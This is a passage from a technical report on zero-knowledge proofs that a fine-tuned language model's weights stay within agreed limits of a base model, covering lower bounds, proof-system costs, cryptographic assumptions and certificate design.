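This is about 0.32 for $k = t$ and 0.475 for $k = 3t$. With 400 independent subsets, Bob can tell the two cases apart with an error below 1%.

The linear bound that both versions cite comes from *The One-Way Communication Complexity of Hamming Distance* (Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2008). In that paper's problem, Bob has to tell a distance of at most $n/2 - \sqrt{n}$ from one of at least $n/2 + \sqrt{n}$. For a list of 16.8 million bits, he would have to tell 8,384,512 differences from 8,392,704. In the theorem's problem, with $t$ at 10%, he has to tell 1.7 million from 5 million. Jayram and colleagues mention in their introduction that telling a distance of $d$ from one of $(1+\varepsilon)d$ takes only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, whatever $d$ is, and credit this to an algorithm from *Efficient Search for Approximate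 Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensional Spaces* (Kushilevitz, Ostrovsky and Rabani, 2000). The theorem's problem is the case $\varepsilon = 2$.

How the cost depends on the gap is now known exactly, up to a constant factor. Chakrabarti and Regev (2010), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance*, proved that telling $n/2 - g$ from $n/2 + g$ takes on the order of

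$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{n^2}{g^2}\right\}$$

bits, even if Alice and Bob can send messages back and forth. For $g = \sqrt{n}$ this is $n$, and for $g = n/10$ it is 100. The method that achieves it is sampling.

This part of the argument can be repaired by narrowing the gap. A sound verifier has to reject every distance above $t$, not only those above $3t$, so the reduction could use a gap of about $\sqrt{n}$ around $t$. Chakrabarti and Regev show that distinguishing distances on either side of a gap this narrow takes a linear number of bits of communication whenever $t$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ and not too close to $n$. The communication problem is then as hard as the theorem requires.

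### Alice cannot run the prover

The other flaw can't be repaired that way. A prover needs both the base weights and the fine-tuned weights to make a proof, and Alice has only one of them, so she can't produce the message that the reduction has her send. The April version has the same flaw, so a short proof doesn't give a short message in either version.

What the verifier sees also matters. In the April version's definition of statistical soundness, the verifier has both sets of weights. It can count the changed weights itself, so an empty proof is complete and sound, and the theorem is false under that definition. In the revision's reduction, the verifier has the fine-tuned weights and the proof, but no commitment to the base. A cheating prover could then pretend that the base was identical to the fine-tuned model, so no proof of any length is sound.

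The question makes sense only if the prover sees both lists and the verifier has one list and some trustworthy information about the other. *Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity* (Gur and Raz, 2013) analyses an arrangement of this kind, in which a prover who sees $x$ and $y$ publishes a proof, and Alice and Bob check it by exchanging bits, using shared random numbers that the prover can't see. For the narrow gap around $n/2$, the length of the proof times the number of bits exchanged must be at least on the order of $n$, and Gur and Raz give a protocol that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The proof therefore has to be as long as the model only if Alice and Bob exchange a constant number of bits. If they exchange about $\sqrt{n}$ bits, a proof of about $\sqrt{n}$ bits is nearly enough.

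A method that goes back to Aaronson and Wigderson shows how this can work. Suppose the lists consist of bits, and arrange each as a square grid. For every column $j$, let $x_j(X)$ be the polynomial that takes the values in Alice's column at $X = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and let $y_j(X)$ be the same for Bob's column. The prover sends the polynomial

$$S(X) = \sum_j \big(x_j(X) - y_j(X)\big)^2$$

The value $S(i)$ is the number of differences in row $i$, so the values for all rows add up to the Hamming distance. To check that $S$ is genuine, Alice evaluates her column polynomials at a secret random point and sends Bob the results. Bob evaluates his own polynomials at the same point, adds up the squared differences and compares the total with the value of $S$ there.

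For example, let Alice's grid have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and Bob's the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The column differences are $X$ and $X - 1$, so $S = 2X^2 - 2X + 1$. Its values at 0 and 1 are both 1, and they add up to the correct distance of 2. At the random point 3, Alice sends the values 1 and 3. Bob's values are −2 and 1, so the squared differences are 9 and 4, which sum to 13, the value of $S(3)$.

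For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 bits (2.1 MB), the prover sends 8,191 numbers and Alice sends 4,096. In a field of about $2^{64}$ elements, these messages take 66 KB and 33 KB, respectively, and a false $S$ passes with probability about $2^{-51}$, however much computing power the prover has. With a live verifier, the messages can be even shorter. Sum-check, as in the exact norm proof, takes 24 short rounds, and Alice has to supply only one number at the end.

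The revision also claims that making the error negligible raises the bound from order $n$ to order $\lambda n$, where $\lambda$ is the number of times the parties repeat the proof. But repetition is only one way to reduce the error. Alice could instead send her whole list of $n$ entries, which would leave no error.

### No drift class stops an unlimited prover

In a real drift proof, the bank has only a short commitment to the fine-tuned weights, not Alice's trusted message or Bob's list of the weights. This allows a prover with unlimited computing power to cheat under any policy, even one that limits the change to rank 1 or freezes a layer. As the first section explained, many of the possible openings of such a commitment comply with the policy. An unlimited prover could find one and use it in the proof, whatever weights it had really committed to. To bind such a prover, the commitment would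 have to be at least as long as the weights, or 33.5 MB for this one matrix.

The paper's norm, rank and sparse proofs are therefore all computationally sound at best, meaning they are secure only against provers who can't break the commitment. The theorem requires statistical soundness for loose policies, a standard that the paper's own proofs for restricted policies don't meet either. The revision concludes that its protocols use structure "to achieve efficiency that would otherwise be unattainable". That doesn't follow, because loose policies also have short proofs if computational soundness is enough.

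### Short arguments for any drift class

The April version itself concedes that short computational proofs exist for arbitrary classes. Joe Kilian published a general construction in 1992. It starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, which is a long encoding of ordinary evidence with a useful property: a verifier who reads only a few random places in it has a good chance of noticing that the claim is false. The protocol has four steps:

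1. The prover writes out such an encoding for the claim "I know weights that open $C^*$ and whose drift is in the class".
2. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which it sends to the verifier.
3. The verifier picks random places.
4. The prover reveals the entries there, along with the neighbouring hashes that connect each entry to the final one.

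Silvio Micali later removed the interaction by letting a hash function pick the places, as in the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The soundness is computational, because a prover who could find two inputs with the same hash could change its entries after seeing which places were picked. With further masking, the construction can also be zero-knowledge.

Suppose that the encoding has $2^{40}$ entries and that a test of three entries catches a false claim half the time. For an error of $2^{-128}$, the prover opens 384 entries, each with 40 hashes of 32 bytes, for a total of about 490 KB. If the encoding were twice as long, the proof would grow by only 12 KB. The same calculation applies to any drift class that a program can check in a reasonable time. For example, the bank could ask for a proof that at most 10% of the weights changed and that none of them more than doubled.

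The marking method from the last section is a more practical example, and it covers exactly the class in the theorem. Its main sum-check has 24 rounds of about four field elements each, or 3 KB in total. The commitments, openings and range proof add to that size, but the whole proof is about the same length for $k$ = 100 and $k$ = 1.7 million.

The revision's measurements support the same conclusion. A proof of a norm limit takes up 192 bytes in Groth16, a general-purpose proof system that works for any check written as an arithmetic circuit. The revision's specialised proofs take up 67 KB for a norm limit, 15 KB for 100 changed weights and 2.2 KB for rank 8. A Groth16 proof always consists of three group elements, so it would be equally short for any other drift class. The April version gives a size of over 1 GB for a general-purpose proof for a model with 7 billion weights. A Groth16 proof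 cannot be that long, though the circuit or the prover's key could well be that large.

### What a restricted class saves

General-purpose proofs require more work from the prover, who must express the whole check as a circuit, with at least one multiplication per weight for a norm limit, and then perform computationally heavy cryptographic operations for each multiplication. In the revision's comparison, this raises the proving time for one matrix from seconds to hours. A rank-8 limit reduces the check to a single equation, and a frozen layer needs a tiny proof or none. In these restricted cases, the prover usually still has to process every weight, but does much less work on each than in a general-purpose proof.

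Restricted classes also allow simpler protocols, which are easier to implement and to check by hand. But each specialised protocol needs its own security analysis, and the published norm and sparse protocols both have gaps. With a well-studied general-purpose system, only the circuit would need checking. For a small block, where proving time hardly matters, the bank may be better off with the general-purpose proof. That proof also lets the bank write the policy it wants.

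## What do the proofs cost, and what assumptions do they rest on?

To use a drift proof, the firm must commit to its weights, make the proof and send it, and the bank must check it. Sending the proof takes little bandwidth, because the largest reported for a whole model is 3.8 MB. The computation needed for the other steps is less certain, because the newest published prototype only simulated its polynomial commitment. Measurements from a related system suggest that committing to a model of 7 billion weights takes about 15 minutes on one GPU. That system, like many practical proof systems, relies on an elliptic curve. In December 2026, some cryptographers began to doubt that the usual curves are strong enough.

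### The published measurements

Shang and Chen reported one set of costs in April, and the revision with Yu replaced it with another:

| | April version | Revision with Yu |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit, one block | 20–40 KB, 14 ms to check | 67 KB, under 0.4 ms to check |
| Rank 8, one block | 4–10 KB, 5 ms to check | 2.2 KB, under 0.4 ms to check |
| 100 changed weights, one block | 3–5 KB, 9 ms to check | 15 KB, under 0.4 ms to check |
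| Making the proof for one block | no figure | 1.2–199 s |
| Whole model tested | transformer with 7 billion weights | GPT-2, 73 blocks |
| Size of all its proofs | 3.8 MB | 1.7 MB |
| Checking them | 310 ms | 10.5 ms |
| Making them | 8.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes |

According to the April version, its prototype used arkworks, a library with real elliptic-curve arithmetic, and ran on a 32-core processor and an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU. The revision's prototype is a Python program that uses hash trees and a simulated polynomial commitment. Python is much slower than compiled code, yet the revision's checking times are at least 12 times shorter than April's. The simulation is a likely reason, because checking a real opening of KZG, the polynomial commitment that the paper names, requires pairings. These are elliptic-curve operations that test one multiplication between hidden exponents. Optimised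 libraries take roughly a millisecond to compute the two pairings needed per check.

The reported size of the rank proof, 2.2 KB, is more believable. At rank 8 the prover commits to 18 polynomials and opens each one. Each polynomial takes 48 bytes for the commitment, 48 for the opening proof and 32 for the opened value, which comes to 2,304 bytes in total. However, the opened values leak a fingerprint of the drift, and the repaired protocol needs a few more kilobytes to hide them.

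For GPT-2, the reported size and checking time equal the single-block figures multiplied by the number of blocks. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, so 48 attention matrices with a rank limit, 24 feed-forward matrices with a norm limit and one embedding matrix with a sparsity limit would make 73 blocks. Their sizes add up to the reported total:

$$48 \times 2.2 + 24 \times 67 + 15 \approx 1{,}729 \text{ KB}$$

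The whole-model experiment therefore adds little to the single-block measurements. In particular, it doesn't measure the overhead of combining the proofs into one certificate.

The revision also reports drift in layers without LoRA adapters, which is odd because LoRA leaves those layers frozen. Perhaps the experimenters also trained these layers, saved the model in a different number format, or added artificial changes to have something to prove. A frozen layer needs a proof of under 100 bytes, or none if the base model is public. If the 24 feed-forward matrices and the embedding had stayed frozen, the full set of proofs would have shrunk from 1.7 MB to about 110 KB.

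April's figures for the 7-billion-weight model, which the revision drops, don't fit together. The model follows the LLaMA design, which at this size has 128 attention matrices and 96 feed-forward matrices. Taking the middle of each size range, and adding one sparse proof for the embedding, gives

$$96 \times 30 + 128 \times 7 + 4 = 3{,}780 \text{ KB}$$

which matches the reported 3.8 MB. But checking these 225 blocks at the reported speeds would take 2.0 seconds, more than six times the reported 310 ms. The paper also describes the total as covering "thousands of block-level proofs", and even 1,000 of the fastest checks would take 5 seconds. Checking many openings together could explain part of the gap, but the paper gives no breakdown.

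### Why checking should take longer

Even without the simulated commitment, the verification times would be too short for the norm proof, because the verifier must do two large computations that both grow with the size of the block.

One job is to regenerate the random signs. A feed-forward matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 × 3,072 weights, or about 2.4 million, so 40 projections use 94 million signs. A 3 GHz processor core runs 1.2 million clock cycles in 0.4 ms, so it would have to produce 79 signs per cycle, in addition to doing the arithmetic with them.

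The verifier must also check the inner-product proofs. April's prototype used inner-product arguments and range proofs in the style of Bulletproofs. These arguments are short because the prover repeatedly folds the committed vector in half and sends only two group elements each time. Folding also changes the commitment's generators, so to check the last step, the verifier must combine all the original generators into one. This takes as many group operations as the vector has entries. Ma and colleagues report that the server's work per device in their system is also proportional to the length of the device's vector. Combining the generators for 2.4 million entries would take about 0.3 seconds on an A100 at the commitment speeds given below, which is over 700 times the reported limit.

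Hash trees don't remove this work. A path through a hash tree proves the value of one weight, and checking it takes microseconds. But an inner product depends on all the weights, so a prover using only hash paths would have to open every weight. Hash-based proof systems avoid this by first encoding the weights with an error-correcting code, but neither version describes such a step.

The bank can reduce the computation per proof by checking many proofs together. In Ma and colleagues' system, the server checks all devices' proofs in one combined calculation that uses the generators only once, so each additional device adds only a few milliseconds. The same method should work for all blocks of one size in a model. These blocks can also share random vectors, provided that the firm commits to every block before anyone draws the vectors. The stronger test with 256 projections needs 4.3 billion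 random entries for a 4,096 by 4,096 block, which probably takes tens of seconds on one processor core. Sharing the vectors means the bank does this once per block size instead of once per block.

### The comparison with Groth16

According to the revision, the 192-byte Groth16 proof of a norm limit takes about 11 hours to make, about 200 times the longest proving time for any of the revision's own proofs. The 11-hour figure looks like a scaled-up estimate rather than a timed run, because it equals 16 times 42 minutes, and a matrix with four times as many rows and columns has 16 times as many entries.

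The estimate is also surprisingly high. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 11 hours works out to 2.4 ms per weight. To prove a norm limit, a Groth16 prover should need only a few group operations per weight, and at the GPU speed given below, a group operation on a small number takes about 0.0001 ms. Larger numbers and the other steps take longer, but they can hardly explain a difference of thousands of times.

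One possible reason is that the circuit must show that the weights it squares are the committed ones. If the commitment is a hash, the circuit has to recompute that hash, and SHA-256 takes over 20,000 multiplications for every 64 bytes. Hashing the 33.5 MB matrix would then take more than 10 billion multiplications, hundreds of times as many as computing the norm. Commit-and-prove variants of Groth16 avoid this because the proof refers directly to an elliptic-curve commitment. A fair comparison would use such a variant and run real cryptography on both sides, on the same hardware.

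### What a sum-check proof would cost

Sum-check systems are the more important rival because they keep general-purpose proofs fast for large tables. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents one that proves how well a secret language model scores on text that an auditor picks after the prover commits to the model. A drift proof needs the same commitment to the weights, though most of the paper's other work is irrelevant to drift. Making this commitment took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion weights on one A100, for models of 0.125 to 13 billion weights. At that rate, committing to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes a little over 2 seconds, and a 7-billion-weight model takes 14 to 17 minutes.

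April's time of 8.2 minutes for an entire proof about a model of that size therefore looks too short, because both systems use the curve BLS12-381 and the same kind of GPU. The prototype could have finished that quickly if it made elliptic-curve commitments only for the attention matrices, which hold about 2.1 billion of the weights, and hashed the rest. But the norm proofs for the hashed matrices would then lack the commitments that their inner-product arguments need.

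The firm makes this commitment once per model and reuses it for every policy and every customer. The GPU has to be free of other jobs, though, because Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when it was shared.

The proof should take less time than the commitment. In Liang and colleagues' system, the sum-checks for all the linear layers, which include a pass over every weight, took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds on models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. For 7 billion weights, one such pass would take around 20 to 40 seconds. An exact norm proof needs a few passes, plus a guarantee that the entries are small. A lookup argument can guarantee this by showing that every entry, split into short pieces, appears in a public table of allowed values. The bank then doesn't have to regenerate random vectors, but the firm has to commit to additional tables, and doing so could easily take as long as the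 original commitment. A reasonable guess is therefore that a norm limit on every block of a 7-billion-weight model would take half an hour to an hour on one A100.

A firm that keeps a rank-8 adapter separate from the base needs far less computation. The adapter for all 128 attention matrices has 8.4 million numbers, which the same GPU could commit to in about a second.

Liang and colleagues also show how to keep the verifier's work small without a trusted setup. They arrange a table of $2^{24}$ entries as 4,096 rows and commit to each row separately. To open the table's polynomial at a random point, both sides combine the rows into one, with weights that depend on the point, and the prover gives an inner-product argument for that row. The verifier does about 8,200 group operations instead of 16.8 million, but the commitment to the table grows from 48 bytes to 197 KB. Treating the whole 7-billion-weight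 model as one table would require about 3 MB of commitments. Their verifier checks a much larger proof, which covers the model's calculations on 512 tokens, in under half a second without a GPU.

### Choosing a proof system

The table compares the main options for a block of $2^{24}$ weights. The Groth16 row is for a complete proof, and the others are for opening one value of a committed polynomial, which is the basic step in the sum-check, rank and sparse proofs.

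| System | Proof size | Verifier's work | Trusted setup | Main assumption | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | a few pairings | one per circuit | pairing-friendly curves | breaks it |
| KZG | about 100 bytes | a few pairings | one, reusable | pairing-friendly curves | breaks it |
| Bulletproofs | about 2.4 KB | 16.8 million group operations | none | discrete logarithms | breaks it |
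| Row commitments | about 1.3 KB, plus a 197 KB commitment | about 8,200 group operations | none | discrete logarithms | breaks it |
| Hash-based | typically 100–500 KB | thousands of hashes | none | a secure hash function | no known break |
| Lattice-based | about 50 KB | depends on the design | none | short vectors in lattices are hard to find | no practical attack known |

The lattice figure comes from Greyhound, a 2024 polynomial commitment scheme whose proofs are 53 KB for polynomials with about a billion coefficients. Some published sizes are for proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge, and masking the secrets would make those proofs larger.

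A trusted setup produces public parameters from a secret number that the participants must then destroy, because anyone who keeps it can prove false claims. Many parties usually generate the number together, so that the setup is secure if at least one of them is honest. With Groth16, they have to repeat part of the setup for every new circuit, and so for every new kind of policy or block size. KZG needs only one setup, but the prover's copy of the parameters for a block of this size is about 800 MB. For users who don't trust a setup, Shang and Chen suggest inner-product or hash-based commitments, which have larger proofs and slower checking.

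Hash-based systems can be very fast for the prover, partly because many of them use small fields, with primes of 31 or 64 bits. But the norm and rank proofs used to measure drift assume a prime of about 255 bits in their protections against wraparound. With a 31-bit prime, even one encoded weight may not fit, a sum of squares wraps around almost at once, and a matrix of high rank can easily have low rank modulo the prime. These systems draw their random points from a larger extension of the field, which makes the random-point check reliable but doesn't stop the wraparound. To stop it, the prover would have to split each number into several pieces and prove that the carries are correct, which would cancel part of the speed advantage.

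The security of hash-based systems also became a little less clear in 2025. These systems stretch the data with an error-correcting code, and the verifier samples a few positions to test whether the committed values are close to a valid codeword. If the code doubles the length of the data, the proved bounds give half a bit of security per sample, so an error of $2^{-128}$ takes 256 samples. Many designers relied on a conjecture about "proximity gaps", under which each sample adds a full bit and 128 are enough. In November 2025, several papers, including one by Crites and Stewart, disproved the strongest form of the conjecture. No practical attack followed, but a cautious buyer would ask for a number of samples based on the proved bounds, which can make the proof up to twice as large.

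In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked the Fiat–Shamir transformation as applied in GKR, a protocol that uses sum-check to verify a circuit layer by layer. For any hash function, they can build a circuit that computes the hash internally and so predicts the challenges, and then get the verifier to accept a false statement about that circuit. A norm limit is a fixed sum of squares with no hash inside it, so the attack doesn't carry over directly. It would be a concern if the firm supplied the circuit, so the bank should write the circuit itself or take it from a neutral party, especially when the policy is a general program.

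### Elliptic curves in December 2026

For proof systems built on elliptic curves, the curve sets the overall level of security. The random-point check in the rank proof has an error of about $2^{-242}$, but computing a discrete logarithm on BLS12-381 should take about $2^{128}$ steps, and a prover who could do that could cheat without relying on chance. Liang and colleagues report a similar gap for their system. Its statistical errors add up to less than $2^{-209}$, but its total security is about 127 bits, limited almost entirely by the curve.

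In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to cryptography that resists quantum computers. According to its press release, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some systems now in use. The agency did not name those systems, but Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes a list of algorithms that operators should look for. The list includes most elliptic curves and all pairing-based cryptography, on which KZG and Groth16 are based. An algorithm can be on the list without being insecure because, as Garrett points out, the NSA normally recommends only one algorithm of each kind.

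Experts disagree about what the advisory implies. Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst, in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and the same list could have appeared without any new attack. Cook's *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) mentions rumours that an $n$-bit curve provides $n/3$ bits of security instead of $n/2$. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

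If the rumour is true and applies to BLS12-381, whose group has about $2^{255}$ elements, the security of a drift proof on that curve would fall from about 128 bits to 85, well below the usual minimum of 112 bits in US government standards. A larger curve would restore the lost security against such an attack, but it would make commitments slower and proofs longer, and it would not help against a quantum computer. Until the details are public, a certificate that must remain convincing for many years should not depend on a 256-bit curve alone.

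### The lattice findings

Lattice-based proofs are one way to avoid elliptic curves, but on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes cryptography faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ for lattices with a fixed number of components, where $n$ is the size of each component. That is far less than exponential when $n$ is very large. At the sizes in use, the attack is infeasible, because even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard parameters. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm has an advantage only when $n$ is extremely large, while the standards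 use 256, 512 or 1,024.

NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should adopt them sooner. CIRG also recommends continuing the transition, but it expects improved versions of the attack and advises choosing the highest security level an application can support.

These statements cover encryption and signatures, not proof systems. LaBRADOR, the lattice-based proof system whose projections could also repair the norm proof, uses components of size 64. The attack gains its advantage from large components, so LaBRADOR is probably even safer from it than the standards are. Anthropic found no improvement on attacks against unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using them. A proof system built on unstructured lattices would be more cautious but slower.

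Neither set of findings affects hash-based proofs. They are currently the safest option for a certificate that must last, even though they are large.

### Which fails first, soundness or secrecy?

If somebody breaks the elliptic curve behind a drift proof, the bank has more to lose than the firm. Take a commitment to a single number, $C = g^m h^\rho$. Nobody is supposed to know the exponent $x$ for which $h = g^x$. A firm that could compute $x$ could open the commitment to any other number $m'$, because

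$$g^m h^\rho = g^{m + x\rho} = g^{m' + x\rho'} \quad\text{when}\quad \rho' = \rho + \frac{m - m'}{x}$$

For example, let exponents work modulo 11 and let $x = 3$. A commitment to 4 with the random number 5 has the exponent $4 + 15 = 19$, which is 8 modulo 11. The firm can also open it to 1 with the random number 6, since $1 + 18$ is also 19. A firm that can do this could commit to an update of rank 200 and prove rank 8 using other weights.

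The same attack doesn't reveal the firm's secrets. An outsider who computes the exponent of $C$ learns only that $m + 3\rho$ is 8 modulo 11. Exactly one $\rho$ fits each possible $m$, and every $\rho$ was equally likely. Liang and colleagues add such a random factor to each row commitment and mask the other messages, so the secrecy of the weights doesn't depend on the difficulty of any computation. Groth16 has the same property, and a leaked setup secret also damages only soundness. A firm can therefore publish a properly masked proof of this kind today without putting its weights at risk, even if attackers store the proof until they have a quantum computer.

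If someone breaks the proof system, old certificates lose their value, because anyone with the attack could forge one and backdate it. The bank can protect itself by having an independent party record a hash of each certificate when it arrives. A certificate recorded before the attack was possible is still good evidence. The bank should also set an expiry date, after which it asks for a new proof under a stronger system.

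Hash-based proofs would probably also lose soundness before secrecy. Soundness requires that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, called a collision. Secrecy requires that nobody can recover a randomised input from its hash, which is usually much harder than finding a collision. Researchers found collisions for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, but recovering inputs from MD5 hashes is still impractical.

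Lattice-based proofs can instead fail to keep the weights secret. Their short commitments are typically binding if one lattice problem is hard and hiding if a related one, Module-LWE, is hard. Anthropic's algorithm applies to some versions of Module-LWE. If a later attack of this kind became practical, an attacker could try to recover the secret weights from a stored proof. A new proof or an expiry date would not prevent this, so a firm that chooses a lattice-based system should use larger parameters for secrecy than the certificate's lifetime alone would require.

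## How do proofs about single layers become a certificate for the model being served?

A drift proof covers only one block, but the bank wants to know about the whole model, and above all about the model that answers its questions. Combining the block proofs into a certificate is mostly bookkeeping, but mistakes can leave parts of the model unchecked. To link the certificate to the answers, the bank must either get a further proof for each answer it wants to check or trust the maker of the firm's hardware.

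### From blocks to one certificate

Shang and Chen describe the workflow in their April version:

1. The two sides agree on a policy, which gives each block a drift class, or several classes that its drift must meet at once.
2. The firm commits to every block of the fine-tuned model.
3. It joins the block commitments in a hash tree. The single hash at the top, the root, stands for the whole model.
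4. It makes a drift proof for each block and labels it with the block's position and class.
5. The bank checks that every block commitment belongs to the root, checks every proof, and accepts only if all of them pass.

For the last step, the bank needs its own list of blocks, taken from the base model's file. If the bank checks only the proofs it receives, the firm can leave a block out. The results in the revision, *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026), suggest that this can easily happen. The certificate for GPT-2 has 73 blocks, all large matrices. The model also has position embeddings, biases and normalisation vectors, about 0.9 million weights in total. The policy mentions the normalisation vectors, but the 73 blocks don't include them. A safe rule is that any block the policy doesn't name must stay frozen, which takes almost no work to prove.

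When a policy sets two limits on one block, such as rank at most 8 and norm at most 3, the firm makes two proofs, which must refer to the same commitment. Knowledge soundness and binding then ensure that both proofs are about the same weights, so a single drift meets both limits. The April prototype uses hash trees for norm proofs and polynomial commitments for rank proofs, and its description includes no proof that the two commitments contain the same weights. Without such a proof, a firm could commit to a tiny drift of full rank in the hash tree and a very large drift of rank 1 in the polynomial commitment, and pass both checks.

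Some honest changes don't fit any such combination. A firm might add a rank-8 adapter to a matrix and also edit 100 of its weights by hand. The drift is then the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part, which can have rank 108 and hardly any zero entries. The random-point check still works if both parts use the same polynomial encoding. The right-hand side of the equation becomes the adapter's terms plus the listed edits.

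### How the limits add up

The revision limits each of GPT-2's 24 feed-forward matrices to a norm of 3. Squared norms add up across blocks, so the policy allows these matrices together a norm of

$$\sqrt{24 \times 3^2} \approx 14.7$$

With the published 40-projection test, whose slack factor is at least 4.4, the total can reach about 65. If the bank wants a total of 3, it could limit each matrix to $3/\sqrt{24} \approx 0.61$, but this would reject a firm that changed one layer by 2 and no others. The exact norm proof avoids this by keeping each block's squared norm in a hidden commitment. If the commitments are additively homomorphic, the bank can combine all 24 into a commitment to their sum, and the firm gives one range proof that the sum is at most 9. The bank doesn't learn how the change is distributed among the layers.

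The chance that at least one false block proof passes is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities. For the 225 matrices of a 7-billion-weight model, an error probability of $2^{-128}$ per matrix gives a total of about $2^{-120}$, which is still negligible. But if an honest firm has a 0.5% chance of failing each norm test, its chance of failing at least one of 24 tests can be as high as 12%.

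With a weak test, the source of the random challenges also matters. Suppose a firm's drift is twice the limit in all 24 matrices and spread over many weights. In the 40-projection test, each matrix passes about 32% of the time. If the challenges for each block depend only on that block's commitment, the firm can retry one block at a time and needs about 75 tries in all. If all challenges come from the root, any retry changes the challenges for every block, so all 24 matrices must pass at once, which has probability $0.32^{24}$, or about one in 750 billion. Deriving the challenges from the root doesn't help against a firm that breaks the limit in a single matrix, so the certificate still needs the stronger test with 256 projections.

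### Successive releases

Firms update their models, and the April version suggests a chain of certificates, each comparing a release with the one before. If one link fails, every later release loses its certificate. A chain also lets the model move further from the original with every release. Ten updates of rank 8 can add up to a change of rank 80, and ten updates of norm ε can add up to 10ε if they all point the same way. Over 512 releases, rank-8 updates could turn a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix into any other matrix of that size.

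A chain can also reject an honest firm. Suppose the firm trains a new rank-8 adapter on the original base for every release. Each release's drift from the base then has rank 8, but two successive releases differ by $A_2B_2 - A_1B_1$, which usually has rank 16.

Both problems disappear if every certificate compares the release with the original base model. Such a proof takes about as much work as one comparing successive releases, and the bank can check it without the earlier certificates. An additional limit between successive releases is still useful, for instance if the bank has tested one release and wants to know that the next is close to it.

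### What the weights leave out

A model's answers depend on more than its weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove the answers of commercial language-model services. The provider also commits to other details, including the number formats, the order of operations, the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens and back), the chat template, any hidden instructions, and the rules for choosing the next token and for when to stop.

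Each of these can change the answers while the drift stays at zero. If a firm swapped the entries for "yes" and "no" in the table that turns tokens back into text, it would reverse many answers without changing any weights. It could also use a hidden system prompt to instruct the model to recommend the firm's products.

All these files are small compared with the weights, so the firm can put them under the same root. A plain hash is enough for a file that must match the base model's, such as the tokenizer, because the bank can hash the base model's copy and compare the two hashes. For a secret system prompt, the firm needs a hiding commitment, which lets the bank confirm that the prompt hasn't changed since the audit without seeing its contents.

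Parameters that the base model lacks need a separate rule. Prefix tuning, for example, trains extra vectors that the model's attention layers treat like earlier text, and the base model has no corresponding values to subtract. The simpler option is for the policy to forbid new parameter blocks unless it names them. The two sides could instead treat the missing values as zeros and limit the norm of the new ones, but even a prefix of zeros takes some attention away from the user's prompt, so a drift of zero would no longer mean that the model behaves like the base.

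A certificate for bfloat16 weights doesn't cover a 4-bit copy, so Song has the provider commit to the exact bits it deploys and the scales needed to interpret them.

### What repeated certificates reveal

Each certificate may be zero-knowledge on its own, but a series of them with different limits can reveal a lot about the drift. Suppose the drift of one block has a norm of 2.7, and the bank knows only that it is below 8. Halving the range each time, the bank asks for exact proofs with limits of 4, 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and the firm can provide all but those for 2 and 2.5. After these five answers the bank knows the norm is between 2.5 and 2.75, and after ten it would know it to within 0.008. The same method finds the exact rank of a 4,096 by 4,096 drift in at most 13 answers.

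Repeating this for every block would show which layers the firm changed most, and perhaps how long it trained. Refusing a request doesn't hide this information if the firm refuses only when it can't comply. Song similarly points out that, for proofs of single answers, whether a provider can produce a proof reveals information about hidden values.

The firm can prevent the leak by agreeing on one policy before fine-tuning and giving every customer the same certificate. If customers negotiate different limits, they can compare their certificates and do the bisection together.

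### Proving an answer

So far the certificate concerns a set of committed weights, but the bank sees only answers, which could come from any model. Luck and colleagues describe the standard way to tie the answers to the committed weights. The auditor approves the commitment and may sign it. With each answer, the provider then gives a zero-knowledge proof of inference, which shows that the approved weights produce that answer from the prompt. Because the commitment is binding, the provider can't switch to other weights.

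Such proofs used to be very slow, even for small models. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) measured zkGPT, a leading system, on 64 tokens of GPT-2. The proof took 147.7 seconds on a machine with 192 processor cores, more than 1,500 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds needed to compute the answer. Their method splits the proof into parts that cores can work on in parallel, and is up to 6.84 times faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 on 32 processor threads.

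Newer systems that run on GPUs perform far better than this. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves about 111 tokens per second for a 400-billion-weight model that uses 16 billion weights per token.

| System | Model | Text | Time to prove | Hides the weights |
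|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 64 tokens | 147.7 s on 192 processor cores | yes |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 s on one A100, after the commitment | yes |
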